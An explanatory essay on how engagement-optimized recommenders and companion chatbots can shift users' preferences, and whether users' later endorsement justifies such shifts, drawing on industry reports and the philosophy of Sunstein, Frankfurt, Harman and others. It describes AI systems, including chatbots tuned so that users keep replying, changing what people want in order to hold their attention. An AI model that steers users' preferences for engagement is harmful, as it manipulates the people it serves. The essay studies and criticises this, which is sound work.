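# Engagement optimization and preference changes that users later endorse

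## How systems built for engagement come to change what people want

Engagement optimization means training or tuning a system to increase engagement, which is measured use of a product, such as clicks, time spent, messages sent and return visits. Companies optimize social media feeds this way, as well as companion chatbots, which people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. These systems can change what their users want, so someone who has used a feed for a year may want things they did not want before. Researchers use the term "preference shift" for a lasting change in what a person wants or would choose.

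Some people regret the change in what they want, while others endorse it, meaning they approve of it on reflection. Their approval is hard to interpret as evidence, because the system that changed their preferences may also have influenced it.

Suppose a woman who reads novels in the evening installs a short-video app because a friend keeps sending her links. A year later, she watches videos at the hour when she used to read, and she says she is glad of the change.

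### The training loop

A video app predicts how much a user would engage with each of many candidate videos, shows her one with a high prediction, records what she does, and uses that to adjust its next predictions.

The prediction step is open to inspection at X, the social network that used to be Twitter. The company published the code of its For You feed in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. In the documentation for the May release, X (2026) describes a model that takes in a user's history of likes, replies and shares and estimates, for every candidate post, the probability of fifteen different actions. They include liking the post, replying, clicking, lingering on it and following its author. The program multiplies each probability by a weight and ranks posts by the total:

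score = Σ weight × P(action)

Blocking, muting and reporting carry negative weights, so a post that would probably annoy the user ranks lower. None of the fifteen weighted signals measures whether she will be glad the next day that she saw it.

Engineers at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company with 400 million daily users, treat the time people stay in the app as their most important metric. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes in detail how they record viewings and reward the model for playing time. Raw seconds would favour long videos, so the program compares each viewing with the same user's earlier viewings of videos of similar length and computes a percentile. Viewings in the top quarter of a training batch count as successes, those where the user pressed "dislike" count as failures, and the program ignores the rest. If the woman in the example watches a video to the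 end and then wishes she had gone to bed, the viewing can still count as a success unless she presses "dislike".

The model also learns from responses to its own recommendations. Kuaishou's engineers trained one version only on responses to an older system's choices and another on a mixture that included responses to the new model's choices. In the main app, the first version raised stay time by 0.165 percent over the previous model but reduced the number of videos viewed. The second raised stay time by 0.227 percent and increased the number of videos viewed. Engineers at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, gave up some reliability in a recommender so that it could learn from users in real time, as Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022) describe in *Monolith*.

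Chatbots can run on the same cycle. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai Research tuned its companion bots. In the simplest version, a bot's message counts as engaging if the user writes back. The company trained a scoring model on such labels, had the chatbot draft several replies at each turn, and sent the highest-scoring one. Conversations became up to 70 percent longer, and user retention rose by more than 30 percent.

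Meta's process for training social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger is less direct. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) states the goal as broader and deeper engagement. Across fifteen generations of the model, the strongest releases raised breadth by 8.8 percent and depth by 19.4 percent in week-long tests. But the main training signal was trained annotators' rankings of how engaging the replies were. Signals from users, such as whether they continued the conversation within ten minutes, were secondary.

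None of these figures measures a change in preferences. If people stay longer during a test week, the system may have become better at finding what they already wanted, or it may have misjudged what they wanted and they accepted what it offered. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) uses the term "embedding bias" for a mismatch between a system's estimate of users' preferences and their true preferences, and warns that a recommender optimized only for short-term engagement can get stuck in a poor equilibrium. A narrower feed is therefore weak evidence that a user's preferences have narrowed.

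### Change without a plan

A video app can increase engagement by finding videos that suit a user's tastes or by changing those tastes to suit the videos it has. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) points out that standard metrics don't account for the change itself. A system that overwrote someone's preferences would still perform well by those metrics if the person stayed engaged. Some preferences are easier to satisfy because more content exists for them, and strong tastes lead to more use than mild ones. Training for long-term engagement therefore creates an incentive to move people towards such preferences, even if nobody at the company intends it.

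In simulations by Carroll and colleagues, a recommender that looked only at the next click still shifted users' preferences, even though it gained nothing from preparing them for later. The simulated users' preferences changed according to a model from earlier research. A recommender that planned ahead drove those preferences to a single point, and the short-sighted one pushed them the same way, though less far. Under random recommendations, preferences stayed more spread out and drifted in the opposite direction. The researchers used random recommendations as a rough baseline for how preferences would have developed without a recommender.

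The result depends on the assumed psychology of the artificial users, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledged that the extent of harmful influence in practice was still unmeasured. But the result is enough to show that a system can change what people want without any intention to do so. In the example, the woman lingers over a baking video on Monday, so on Tuesday the app shows her more baking. She grows a little fonder of it and lingers longer, so the app shows her even more, though each time it has only predicted her next response correctly.

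The simulation doesn't show how a real person's wants grow under this treatment. Psychologists have studied at least three routes: habit, cue-triggered wanting, and taste learned through exposure. All three can produce the same record on the company's servers, such as a session that starts at nine every evening, but they feel quite different to the user.

### Habit

A habit is a learned link that lets a context trigger a response without a new decision. According to *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* (Wood, Mazar and Neal, 2021), a habit forms when a person repeats a rewarded action in a stable setting and memory gradually ties the action to the cues around it. The cues then bring the action to mind even without the goal that first motivated it. In the example, the sofa and the hour after dinner used to bring the novel to mind, and now they bring the phone to mind. She can still override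 the habit if she has the motivation and the opportunity.

In Anthony Dickinson's classic 1985 experiment, rats trained for a long time to press a lever for food kept pressing after the food had lost its value to them. People behave similarly. In one experiment, hungry participants who had practised choosing carrots kept choosing them even when M&M's were available. Students with a strong habit of taking the bus kept taking it, whatever they said they intended.

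Some psychologists reject this account. Arie Kruglanski and Ewa Szumowska hold that all human action serves some goal, so the bus rider must have a goal that the researchers missed. Wood and colleagues answer that nobody could refute this claim, since one can always propose another hidden goal. They cite experiments in which habits also persisted regardless of people's implicit attitudes.

Strictly speaking, a habit is not a want, since a rat can keep pressing a lever out of habit for food it no longer values. But a habit can lead to a want. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) stress in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that behaviour often comes before a preference and gives rise to it.

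### Wanting and liking

Liking here means the pleasure a person gets from something while having it. Wanting is the motivation to get it, which cues can trigger and which can grow without any increase in pleasure. People treat the two as the same thing in everyday speech, and most neuroscientists did too until the late 1980s. The psychologist Kent Berridge recalls in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* that he and his colleagues shared this assumption until their own work on rats forced them to drop it.

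The prevailing theory held that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced the pleasure of rewards. To test this, researchers needed a sign of pleasure that did not depend on how hard an animal would work, so they used facial expressions. Rats, like human infants, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes rats that had lost 98 to 99 percent of the dopamine in the brain's main reward regions. These rats never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward, but they showed the normal expressions of pleasure when experimenters infused a sweet solution into their mouths. They could even learn to dislike the taste, and then gaped at it, so their expressions still followed the value of what they were tasting.

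Raising dopamine made rats pursue and eat more food, but they showed no more signs of pleasure. *The Addict in Us all* (Dill and Holton, 2014), a philosophical study that draws on this research, adds that rats on amphetamine will work much harder for something even if it gives them no pleasure.

Studies of people also suggest that wanting can change without liking. Robinson and Berridge cite experiments in which suppressing dopamine lowered people's reports of wanting a reward but not of liking it. They also describe patients with Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine, who gave normal ratings to chocolate milkshakes even when they were apathetic about getting them. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed alcohol use disorder wanted alcohol more over time, while their liking for it stayed high and steady.

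Robinson and Berridge based a theory of addiction on the difference between wanting and liking. According to the theory, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system of vulnerable people over-react to cues for the drug, and this can last for years after they stop. The wanting comes in bursts, when a cue appears. Uncertainty strengthens it. For example, rats are more attracted to a cue that predicts a reward half the time than to one that predicts it every time. A feed is also uncertain, because the next video may be delightful or dull, but applying findings about rats and food cues to people and videos is reasoning by analogy.

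Researchers disagree about how far the analogy applies. *Putting desire on a budget* interprets the animal work differently. When food takes no effort to get, changing an animal's dopamine does not change which food it prefers. It does so only when the preferred food requires effort. If dopamine mainly governs how much effort an animal will spend, it may explain little about a feed, where reaching the next item takes only a flick of the thumb. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* treats the separation of wanting from liking as an exception, often caused by drugs, artificial stimulation or illness. On this view, people ordinarily want things roughly in proportion to their reward value.

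Dill and Holton take a middle position that fits feeds better. They deny that surfing the web hijacks dopamine as a drug does, but argue that even ordinary cue-triggered desires operate independently of a person's judgment about what is good. They contrast these with desires that rest on reasons. A longing for a new gadget fades when the person reads uniformly bad reviews, whereas a craving for chocolate persists when the person learns that chocolate is unhealthy.

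They also distinguish such cravings from habits, which people can usually override once they notice them, whereas a craving stays strong even after the person becomes aware of it. If the woman finds the phone in her hand and puts it down easily, habit is the better explanation, but if she keeps thinking about it afterward, wanting is. Laboratory tests that look for habit by checking whether an animal keeps working for a devalued reward are less conclusive, because, as Robinson and Berridge object, the animal may persist because of amplified wanting.

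They now extend their theory to some people with behavioural addictions, citing brain-imaging work on binge eating, gambling and compulsive sex. These conditions are quite different from the average person's phone use. The laboratory work suggests that a feed could make people want to use it more without liking it more, but surveys of users are needed to find out whether feeds do this.

### Taste learned through exposure

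A third, more cheerful route is the mere-exposure effect, in which people tend to grow fonder of what they see often. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) applies it to a fictional user, Alice, who dislikes sport but whose feed keeps showing it to her. The closest evidence comes from advertising research. In one experiment, people saw pictures of invented products in various proportions. Each extra exposure raised their rating of those proportions by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but by only 0.03 when the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was.

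Curmei and colleagues turn the effect into a simple rule. They represent a user's preferences and an item's features as points in the same space, and each exposure moves the preferences a fixed fraction γ of the way towards the item:

new preference = old preference + γ × (item − old preference)

With γ at 0.1, a value chosen only for illustration, showing Alice the same item ten times would move her preferences about 65 percent of the way toward it.

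Pleasure also fades with repetition. Curmei and colleagues cite evidence of this, including a study in which three fifteen-second viewings of a painting lowered people's happiness with it by about 12 points out of 100. Alice might also learn from reward, moving towards the sports clips if they turn out better than she expected and away from them if they disappoint her. The researchers ran their models only in simulation, and they say the models need empirical validation before being applied to real systems.

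When exposure does work, people come to like something more as well as want it more. The woman in the example would then enjoy short videos more than she could have a year earlier, and she would be right if she said so.

### What a person may endorse

"I'm glad" can mean several things. She may approve of the activity, because the videos are fun and the evening was well spent. She may approve of wanting the videos, and be content to be someone who looks forward to them. Or she may approve of the change that made her want them, including the app's part in it. Franklin and colleagues similarly distinguish preferences from meta-preferences, which are about what one's preferences are or will be, and from preference-change preferences, which are about how preferences come about.

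She can easily give one of these approvals without the others. She can enjoy tonight's videos but wish she did not want them every night. She can be at peace with wanting them but object when she learns that the app inferred her tastes from what she lingered on when she was tired. She can also approve of the whole change, perhaps because novels kept her awake and she was looking for something lighter, but find tonight's selection poor.

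Companies mostly measure approval of single items. Chai asks for star ratings on about five percent of its bots' responses, and Meta's engineers use the thumbs-up. Kuaishou's engineers write that such feedback signals "directly reflect real user preferences," but at most the signals reflect what a user did with the item in front of her. Surveys that ask people whether they are satisfied with an app are better because they cover the activity as a whole, but a high score still doesn't show whether people approve of wanting to use the app or of how they came to want it. Readers of such studies often mistake satisfaction for these other kinds of approval.

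### The evening reader's gladness

If a friend had asked the woman, the week before she installed the app, whether she wanted to become someone who watches videos instead of reading, she would have said no. A year later, she says she is glad of the change. In between, the app has changed what she enjoys and what she hopes for from an evening, and she now judges her evenings by those new standards. Her case is a self-ratifying preference shift, which is a change in preferences that produces the endorsement later used to judge it acceptable.

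Some welcome changes are different. If she had wanted for years to learn to cook, and the videos taught her, she could approve of them by a standard she held before she used the app. If she regretted the change, there would be no endorsement to explain. If she would have stopped reading anyway, because of a new baby or failing eyesight, the app would be responsible for little of the change.

Self-ratification also happens outside apps. People who learn to love opera, or who become parents, often judge the change by values they acquired along the way, and few would call them deceived. The app differs because its makers kept the versions that held people's attention, and they would have kept the same versions if she had been miserable but stayed just as long. Her gladness may even have helped them, since a user who approves of how she spends her evenings has little reason to delete the app.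 Selecting for return visits could therefore favour changes that users come to approve of, whether or not those changes do them any good.

An endorsement test is any rule that calls a preference change acceptable if the changed person endorses it. The evening reader passes if she is glad about the change itself. Defenders of such a rule say she is the best judge of her own evenings. Critics reply that the app helped shape her judgment.

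## The case for letting later endorsement decide

The best-known endorsement test comes from public policy. In their 2008 book *Nudge*, the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein recommended small changes to the setting in which people choose, such as moving the fruit to the front of a cafeteria counter. A nudge leaves every option open but makes people more likely to choose one of them. They wanted nudges to "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves". In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) explains that the aim is to improve people's welfare, and that their own judgments are a good but imperfect way to check whether a nudge has done so.

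Governments that nudge people at least profess to care about their welfare, whereas a company may train its feed only for engagement. The test can apply to both, because it concerns how people judge the result, whatever the motive behind it. Thaler and Sunstein also discuss companies, in a passage that Sugden (2016) quotes in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* They note that some firms sell cigarettes and others help people quit. If some consumers make choices that are bad by their own standards, they write, everyone may have an interest in which firms win.

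### Three kinds of case

People can judge a nudge before or after it happens. Sunstein distinguishes three kinds of case, and in two of them the timing of the judgment hardly matters.

In the simplest cases of later endorsement, people have clear preferences beforehand. Edna, a professor, wants to join her university's retirement plan but has never got around to it. The university starts enrolling everyone automatically and lets them opt out. Edna stays in and is glad. A feed does something similar when it shows a good Spanish course to someone who has been looking for one.

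Other people have a self-control problem and know it. Ted smokes and wishes he had never started. When the government puts graphic pictures of disease on cigarette packets, he can't bear to look at them, so he quits. He welcomes the pictures both before and after he quits.

Sunstein thinks self-control problems are common. He asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue of self-control, large or small, and 70 percent agreed. Sugden (2017), in *'Better off, as judged by themselves'*, objects that it takes very little to agree with this, and that the question's opening words, "Many people believe", are themselves a nudge. He would rather count how many people use tools to restrain themselves. He mentions a British betting firm whose 2.7 million online users locked themselves out of about 3,000 accounts a week with a "panic button".

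In the remaining cases, the nudge creates or changes the preference. A default rule puts Mary in a cheap health plan with limited coverage, and she likes it and has no interest in switching. If the default had been an expensive plan with broad coverage, she would have liked that one just as well. Gretchen enjoys the high-calorie meals in her employer's cafeteria and knows what she is eating. After her employer moves the salads and fruit to the front, she chooses those and enjoys them too. Jonathan used to like talking on the phone while driving. Vivid warnings put him off, and now he can't imagine why anyone would do it.

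The woman who gave up novels for short videos belongs with these people. She wasn't looking for videos or struggling to stop reading. She is more like Gretchen than Jonathan, because the warnings gave Jonathan a reason he can state, whereas the app only made videos easy to reach. Edna and Ted would give the same verdict before and after the change, so it doesn't matter which verdict counts. For Gretchen and the woman who gave up novels, the two verdicts can differ, and defenders of later endorsement would go by the later one.

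### Why trust the later judgment?

One reason is that the later self knows more. Before she installed the app, the woman had never spent an evening watching short videos, so her "no" was partly a guess. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the problem with durian, a fruit that some people love and others despise. Hearing that it smells like dead rats doesn't tell you what it tastes like or how much you will value the taste. After a year with the app, the woman has tried both ways of spending an evening, so it makes sense to trust her later judgment over her earlier one.

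This argument is weaker if her knowledge of the alternative has faded. If she hasn't opened a novel for eleven months, she may remember that reading took effort but forget what it was like to be absorbed in a book. She may also be out of practice and get less from a novel now than she would have before. Her judgment counts for more if she still reads on holiday and prefers the videos.

Defenders can also appeal to acquired tastes. Fabian and Dold (2022), in *Agentic preferences*, describe someone who joins a soccer club for the exercise. Over time, playing becomes connected with seeing friends and watching matches, and he finds it easier to motivate himself. He now values soccer for reasons he didn't have when he joined, but nobody would tell him to discount them. Similarly, a pupil who comes to love poetry through a compulsory course judges the course by standards it helped to give her.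 Defenders can argue that her endorsement still counts, so an endorsement isn't worthless just because the change helped to produce it.

Critics can reply that a good teacher gives reasons and cares about the pupil. Fabian and Dold distinguish education, in which people deliberate consciously about what they want, from nudges, which typically work on quick, instinctive thinking. That difference between a classroom and a feed is real, but people acquire many tastes without deliberating, including tastes for food and sport. They also owe some of their tastes to people who weren't trying to benefit them. A radio station may play a song to keep listeners tuned in for the advertisements, and a listener who comes to love the song has no reason to love it less when she finds that out.

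Finally, if the evening reader's own judgment doesn't settle the matter, someone else's must. Thaler and Sunstein wanted people's lives to go better by their own preferences, "not those of some bureaucrat". Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, link this idea to the liberal political tradition and give two reasons for it. Deferring to choosers may show respect for their judgment, and it may promote their welfare, since they are uniquely placed to know whether a choice has made them better off. An official or engineer who overruled the evening reader would need some other standard for a good evening, and would know much less than she does about her own evenings.

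The two grounds support different conclusions. Respect is a reason to let her go on watching even if she is wrong about what is good for her. To argue that she is right, defenders need the other ground, that she is well placed to know. Whether she is depends on what she has experienced and how well she remembers it.

### Wanting to be moved by a want

Defenders can ask for more than enjoyment and require that a person approve of her desire. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt built an account of free will on the difference between having a desire and approving of it. In a 1971 essay, he distinguished first-order desires, which are desires to do something, from second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. He cared most about the second-order desire for a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. An addict who wants a drug but does not want to be moved by that desire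 acts against his own will when he takes it.

In *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, Frankfurt (2005) argues that people make a desire their own by identifying with it, which means accepting it as an expression of themselves and giving it a place among their priorities. He imagines being revolted by a sudden desire to kill his beloved son. The desire is real, but because he rejects it, he thinks it gives him not even a weak reason to act. A desire that a person accepts is his own, "whether or not it was he that caused himself to have" it.

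Unlike a satisfaction score, Frankfurt's account lets defenders of later endorsement reject some changes that people enjoy and explain why the origin of a want need not matter. Someone who likes the videos but wishes she didn't want them would fail his test. Frankfurt thinks what counts is how people now define and manage themselves. He allows that causes outside our control and "indifferent to our interests and wishes" could happen to produce a free will, in which people are moved by the desires they want to be moved by. A feed trained only for engagement is a good example of such a cause.

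Frankfurt thinks caring about something takes more than being willing to act on a desire for it. You may be quite willing to act on an idle desire to flick a crumb off the table, but you wouldn't mind if the desire vanished. When you care about something, you want to go on wanting it, and you would try to revive the desire if it began to fade. So we can ask whether the evening reader would feel she had lost something if she woke up tomorrow with no interest in short videos. If she wouldn't, she may still be content with her evenings, but she doesn't care about the videos in Frankfurt's sense.

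The account has a weakness that matters for feeds. The philosopher Gary Watson asked in 1975 why second-order desires should have any special authority. If a want needs approval from a higher desire, that desire would seem to need approval from a still higher one, and so on without end. Frankfurt tried several ways to stop the regress. His 1992 attempt, which Peeters (2016) quotes in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, relies on satisfaction, meaning the "absence of any tendency or inclination to alter its condition". On this view, people don't need further approval if nothing in them is pushing for a change.

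That stops the regress, but it also makes the test easier to pass. In his later lectures, Frankfurt says that people usually identify with their desires without noticing, and that they may do so "in weary resignation". On this reading, someone who has never thought about her evenings could pass because she feels no resistance to how she spends them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) notes that, on strict versions of such accounts, even an addict governs himself if he has no objection to his addiction and its effects. Defenders of later endorsement would do better to ask whether a person cares about what she now wants, a test that is harder to pass by default.

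Frankfurt's willing addict, who is delighted to be addicted, raises another difficulty. As the philosopher T. M. Scanlon explains, this addict acts freely when he takes the drug but lacks free will, because it is only a coincidence that he wants the desire that moves him. He would take the drug even if he didn't want that desire. The same would be true of the evening reader if her approval made no difference to how long she watched.

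Even the demanding version addresses only whether a want is a person's own, and a want can be fully her own without being good for her. Frankfurt accepts that people can be at peace with themselves while suffering terribly. To conclude that the change made her better off, defenders still need her judgment that her life has improved.

### A taste for choral music

Suppose a man who has listened to rock since school uses a streaming service trained to keep people listening. One evening it plays him a piece of Renaissance choral music because people with similar listening histories played it to the end. He skips it. A week later he lets another piece run while he cooks. Within a year he can tell the composers apart and buys concert tickets, though he still plays his old records.

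Beforehand, he would have said that choral music was not for him. Now he knows both kinds of music and would be upset to lose his new taste. He also approves of how he got it. When a friend tells him that the service was only trying to keep him listening, he says he was lucky. It is hard to see who could tell him he is mistaken, or why the judgment of his earlier self, who had never sat through a motet, should override his judgment now.

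Almost everyone would accept this change, but his endorsement may not be the only reason. He enjoys the music when the service is switched off, and it has led him to go to concerts. A critic could say that these benefits make the change good and that his approval only follows from them. A defender can answer that these things count as benefits because he values them, and that they show his approval rests on wide experience. The evening reader's case is harder because she may have little to point to besides being glad of the change.

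### Sugden's objection

The economist Robert Sugden argued in 2016 that "as judged by themselves" is ambiguous. It might refer to the choices people would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. But nobody makes those choices, so an expert has to work out what they would be. Sugden imagines Bill, who eats a high-fat diet for years and believes he is eating sensibly. An expert who nudges him away from it is relying on the judgment of a hypothetical, ideal Bill.

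The phrase might instead refer to failings that people admit. Thaler's dinner guests were filling up on cashew nuts, so he took the bowl away, and they thanked him. That counts as their own judgment, but Sugden doubts that people often admit such failings. He imagines Jane, who chooses cake over fruit although she knows what dieticians advise. She might say that she can't resist, but she might equally say that her grandparents were fat and lived long lives, or that expert advice is always changing. Most of the answers he lists don't admit any mistake.

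In his reply, Sunstein appealed to what people actually think after the nudge. This avoids the need for an ideal Bill, and it doesn't require Jane to confess to anything. But Sugden thinks it fails too, and uses one of Sunstein's own examples to show why. Thomas is seriously ill and can't decide whether to have an operation. If his doctor stresses what he could lose by refusing it, he agrees to have it. If the doctor stresses what he could lose by having it, he refuses. Sunstein says Thomas would be content either way.

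Sugden points out that Thomas might look at a medical website shortly before the operation, see the risks put the other way round, and wish he had chosen differently. His judgment depends on how the options were last described, so the doctor can't use it to decide how to describe them. Similarly, the evening reader might say she is glad if asked on the sofa at nine with the phone in her hand, and say the opposite if asked in a bookshop on Sunday morning. She would then have two judgments, and the test would give no way to choose between them.

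Still, Sugden's argument is about nudges that change the context of a choice but not the person's underlying dispositions, whereas a preference shift lasts. The man who loves choral music will say so at home, at work and in the concert hall, so the objection does little to weaken his case. Defenders can allow for this objection by counting only endorsements that hold up across settings. Fabian and Dold similarly propose basing nudges on "agentic" preferences, which stay fairly stable across contexts and which people have learned by trying things and noticing how they feel.

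Stability doesn't help with Mary, however, because she could be steadily content with the cheap plan in one world and the expensive plan in the other. Sunstein accepts that her approval can't decide between them. He would choose by looking directly at her welfare, or by finding out what informed people select when they have to choose actively. He still thinks the test is useful, because it limits what the designers of a choice may do. If Gretchen had disliked the salad, the new layout would have failed the test.

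### Content either way

L. A. Paul, the philosopher who used the durian example, is best known for her work on larger changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* defines a transformative experience as one that teaches people something they could only learn by having it and also changes them in a central way, for instance in their core preferences or life goals. Falling in love or becoming a parent can be transformative.

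According to Fabian and Dold, Paul and Sunstein argued in 2019 that a nudge can be justified if people assent to it afterwards. For example, cafeteria customers might learn that someone had rearranged the counter to encourage healthy eating, and agree that this was in their interest. This is a stricter requirement than liking the food, because the customers must also approve of the change and how it came about.

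Fabian and Dold find even this too permissive. They discuss a proposal to give cafeteria customers smaller plates, which would supposedly correct a visual illusion that makes people take too much food. The researchers who proposed this argued that customers were just as satisfied with the smaller plates. But a plate also signals how much it is normal to eat, so a smaller one might introduce a new bias instead of removing an old one. Customers' satisfaction can't show which happened.

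By 2025, Paul and Sunstein accept that the test doesn't give a unique answer for transformative experiences, because people might be happy with their choices either way. Someone who has a child may be glad of it and unable to imagine life without the child, but might have been just as glad of a life without children. They suggest that welfare may settle such cases, though there are serious questions about whether the two lives can be compared on a single scale.

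Switching from novels to videos is a much smaller change than becoming a parent, but the evening reader's case could have the same structure. If she had never used the app, she might now be glad that she still reads every night. She would endorse her evenings either way, so her gladness about the switch doesn't show that the app made them better.

A defender can accept this and still hold that later endorsement decides whether a change is acceptable. People take parents' approval of having had children seriously without asking them to prove that they are better off than they would have been without children. Similarly, the evening reader's approval might show that the app did not wrong her, without showing that it did her any good. Determining which evenings are better for her also requires evidence about her welfare. This position is more modest than the one Thaler and Sunstein's phrase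 "better off" suggests, since that phrase makes a comparison.

The defender can also keep the test as a way to rule out changes that people come to regret. Companies would then have to ask users about the change in their preferences and stop using versions of a feed that led to changes many of them regretted.

But a veto protects people only if they can come to disapprove of what a system has done to them. Sunstein cites the ending of George Orwell's *1984*, where the broken hero loves Big Brother, and concedes that relying on approval the designers themselves created may not be entirely comforting. He answers that people's approval still matters to their subjective welfare. The philosophers Elizabeth Harman and Dana Howard have argued that later gladness is often a poor justification for a change. A defender can reply that feeds have far less power than Orwell's torturers, and that many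 people who use feeds every day say they wish they didn't.

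## The case that a system cannot justify a change by the endorsement it produced

People often make decisions by imagining how they will feel afterwards. One evening the philosopher Elizabeth Harman had to choose between working on a paper and going to a movie. She decided she had reason to work because she would be glad the next day that she had. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (2009), Harman thinks this was good reasoning, but she shows that reasoning of the same form can lead people to badly wrong conclusions.

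For example, a fourteen-year-old girl is thinking about having a child. She knows that a baby would make it harder to get an education, and that she would be a better mother when she is older. She also knows that if she has the baby, she will love him and be glad she didn't wait, so she concludes that she should have him. Harman thinks she should wait, and treats this as uncontroversial.

The girl's prediction is correct, though. Harman uses "glad" to mean that a person prefers what happened to what would otherwise have happened, whether or not she feels happy about it. She excludes cases where the later preference rests on a mistake, such as a drug that makes people content with terrible choices, or an expedition that turns up misleading evidence of a great discovery. The young mother makes no such mistake. She may admit that her life would have gone better if she had waited, and that she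 would have loved a later child just as much. She still prefers the life with her son in it, and Harman considers that preference reasonable.

### Reasonable later, unreasonable now

The girl needs a principle that Harman calls Reflection for Desires to get from "I'll be glad" to "I should". Roughly, if you reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, and you expect to be no worse at judging then, you should have that preference now.

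A similar principle for beliefs is plausible. Beliefs always aim at the truth, and the truth about a given matter stays the same, so a person can treat a well-informed future self as an expert. But what it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom a person loves, and that changes. The mother's love for her son gives her a reason to prefer that he exists. The girl doesn't love him yet, so she doesn't have that reason.

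This complicates the argument that people should trust the later self because she knows more. She may have learned something, but she has also formed attachments, and both affect her judgment. In Harman's examples, the person can foresee everything relevant beforehand, so only the attachments explain why her later verdict differs.

In Harman's most disputed example, the parents of a deaf baby, Stevie, can give him a cochlear implant, which would let him understand speech. If they decide against it, deafness will shape his character and friendships, and both he and they will probably be glad of their choice. She believes they should still choose the implant, because deafness closes off important possibilities. If she is right, the parents will later reasonably prefer an outcome that was worse in every way they should care about. The young mother's case doesn't show this much, because her son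 would not have existed if she had waited. But the stronger conclusion depends on the claim that being deaf is worse, which many deaf people reject.

Harman's example of joining the Army Reserves in peacetime is closer to the evening reader's case. She imagines that she doesn't mind what others call her laziness and that she likes her tendency to challenge authority. The army would make her tougher and more respectful of authority and teach her to value those traits, so she would be glad she had joined. Harman thinks this reason for joining is as faulty as the girl's, though many people would accept it. The recruit would be judging the army's effects by standards the army gave her, much as the evening reader now judges her evenings by standards she acquired from the app.

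The philosopher Philip Pettit suggested to Harman that she had refuted the principle only for preferences that depend on love. She replied that once the general principle has failed, there is no reason to believe a narrower version. She also discusses a case from Derek Parfit that doesn't involve love. A patient will have either a very painful operation on Saturday or a less painful one on Sunday. On Thursday she would prefer the Sunday operation. But if she wakes on Sunday unable to remember whether she has had an operation, she will hope she had the worse one on Saturday, because then it would be over. Harman thinks both preferences can be reasonable, even though they conflict.

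That is a fair answer to Pettit, but it leaves open whether a taste for short videos deserves the same respect as love for a child. The mother can explain her preference by pointing to her son. If the evening reader can only say that she wants videos now, her gladness may not even be reasonable in Harman's sense, and it would then support the change even less.

### Gladness as evidence

Harman thinks people can still reason from future gladness. On the evening of the movie, things would go better if she worked on her paper. That fact made it true both that she should work and that she would be glad she had. Her future gladness was therefore good evidence that she should work, but it wasn't what made working the right choice.

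Other facts can cancel this evidence. Harman gives a partial list: the gladness would be unreasonable, rest on misleading evidence, come from love and attachment, or come from an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. The last could easily apply to the evening reader, who after a year of videos may find it hard to see herself in a woman who spends every night with a novel.

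Someone who doesn't know about the cancelling fact may reason well and be unlucky. A company that trains its feed for engagement has less of an excuse, because researchers have been publishing for years on how such training can shift preferences.

A seemingly simpler rule is that you can't justify an action by a fact that depends on your doing it. The philosopher Caspar Hare pressed Harman on this idea, which is close to saying that a system can't justify a change by the endorsement it produced. The rule separates Harman's examples well. If she had gone to the movie, she would still have wished that she had worked, so her preference for working didn't depend on working, whereas the girl will prefer having had this child only if she has him.

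Harman doubts that the simple rule fully explains what goes wrong. Some experiences might make it reasonable to regret an action even though it was right and turned out for the best. She calls these reasonable aversions. A person facing such an action would later prefer to have refrained, whether or not she did. Reasoning "I'll be glad I refrained" would then mislead her, even though the preference didn't depend on her choice. Harman leaves open whether such aversions exist. If they do, the simple rule doesn't account for all bad reasoning of this kind, but it could still be right about the girl and the recruit.

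The girl would also be glad if she waited, since she would love a later child. Harman denies that she therefore can't go wrong, because her life would go much better if she waited. Asking which choice would make a person gladder doesn't help either. Harman imagines a mother of four who can barely make ends meet and knows that a fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off. She would be intensely glad of the child if she had it, but only mildly glad of her prudence if she didn't. So even if video watchers were gladder about their evenings than novel readers are about theirs, this wouldn't show that the videos were better for them.

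### The clown's broken legs

In all these cases except Stevie's, people choose for themselves. The evening reader chose to install the app, but the company decided what the app would be trained to do to her. In *Transforming Others*, the philosopher Dana Howard (2015) examines decisions that people make for others and asks whether "you'll be glad I did it" can show that treating someone in a certain way is permissible.

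Parents say this about piano lessons, and the philosopher Gerald Dworkin defended a version of it, describing parents' interference with their children as a wager that the children will later see its wisdom. Howard adds that the children must endorse the decision, which takes more than being pleased with the result. If a father gambles his child's college fund on slot machines and quadruples it, the child may be happy with the money and still think the gamble was wrong.

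Howard shows that even endorsement isn't enough to justify a change, using a story from the journalist A. J. Liebling. An old man from the Fratellini family of clowns explained on French television why there were so few good young clowns. When he was a child, his father, "bless him", had broken his legs so that he would walk comically, and he complained that some people would now disapprove of that.

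The father shouldn't have broken his son's legs even if he himself loved being a clown, was glad that his own father had broken his legs, and correctly predicted that his son would be glad too.

Howard compares this with an example from the political philosopher John Rawls, in which a psychiatrist forcibly treats a patient, changing her philosophical beliefs. Afterwards she endorses both the new beliefs and the treatment. Rawls thought her endorsement was irrelevant to whether the treatment was justified. If the psychiatrist defends the treatment by saying that she will be glad, he can explain her gladness only by saying that he treated her, which doesn't justify the treatment.

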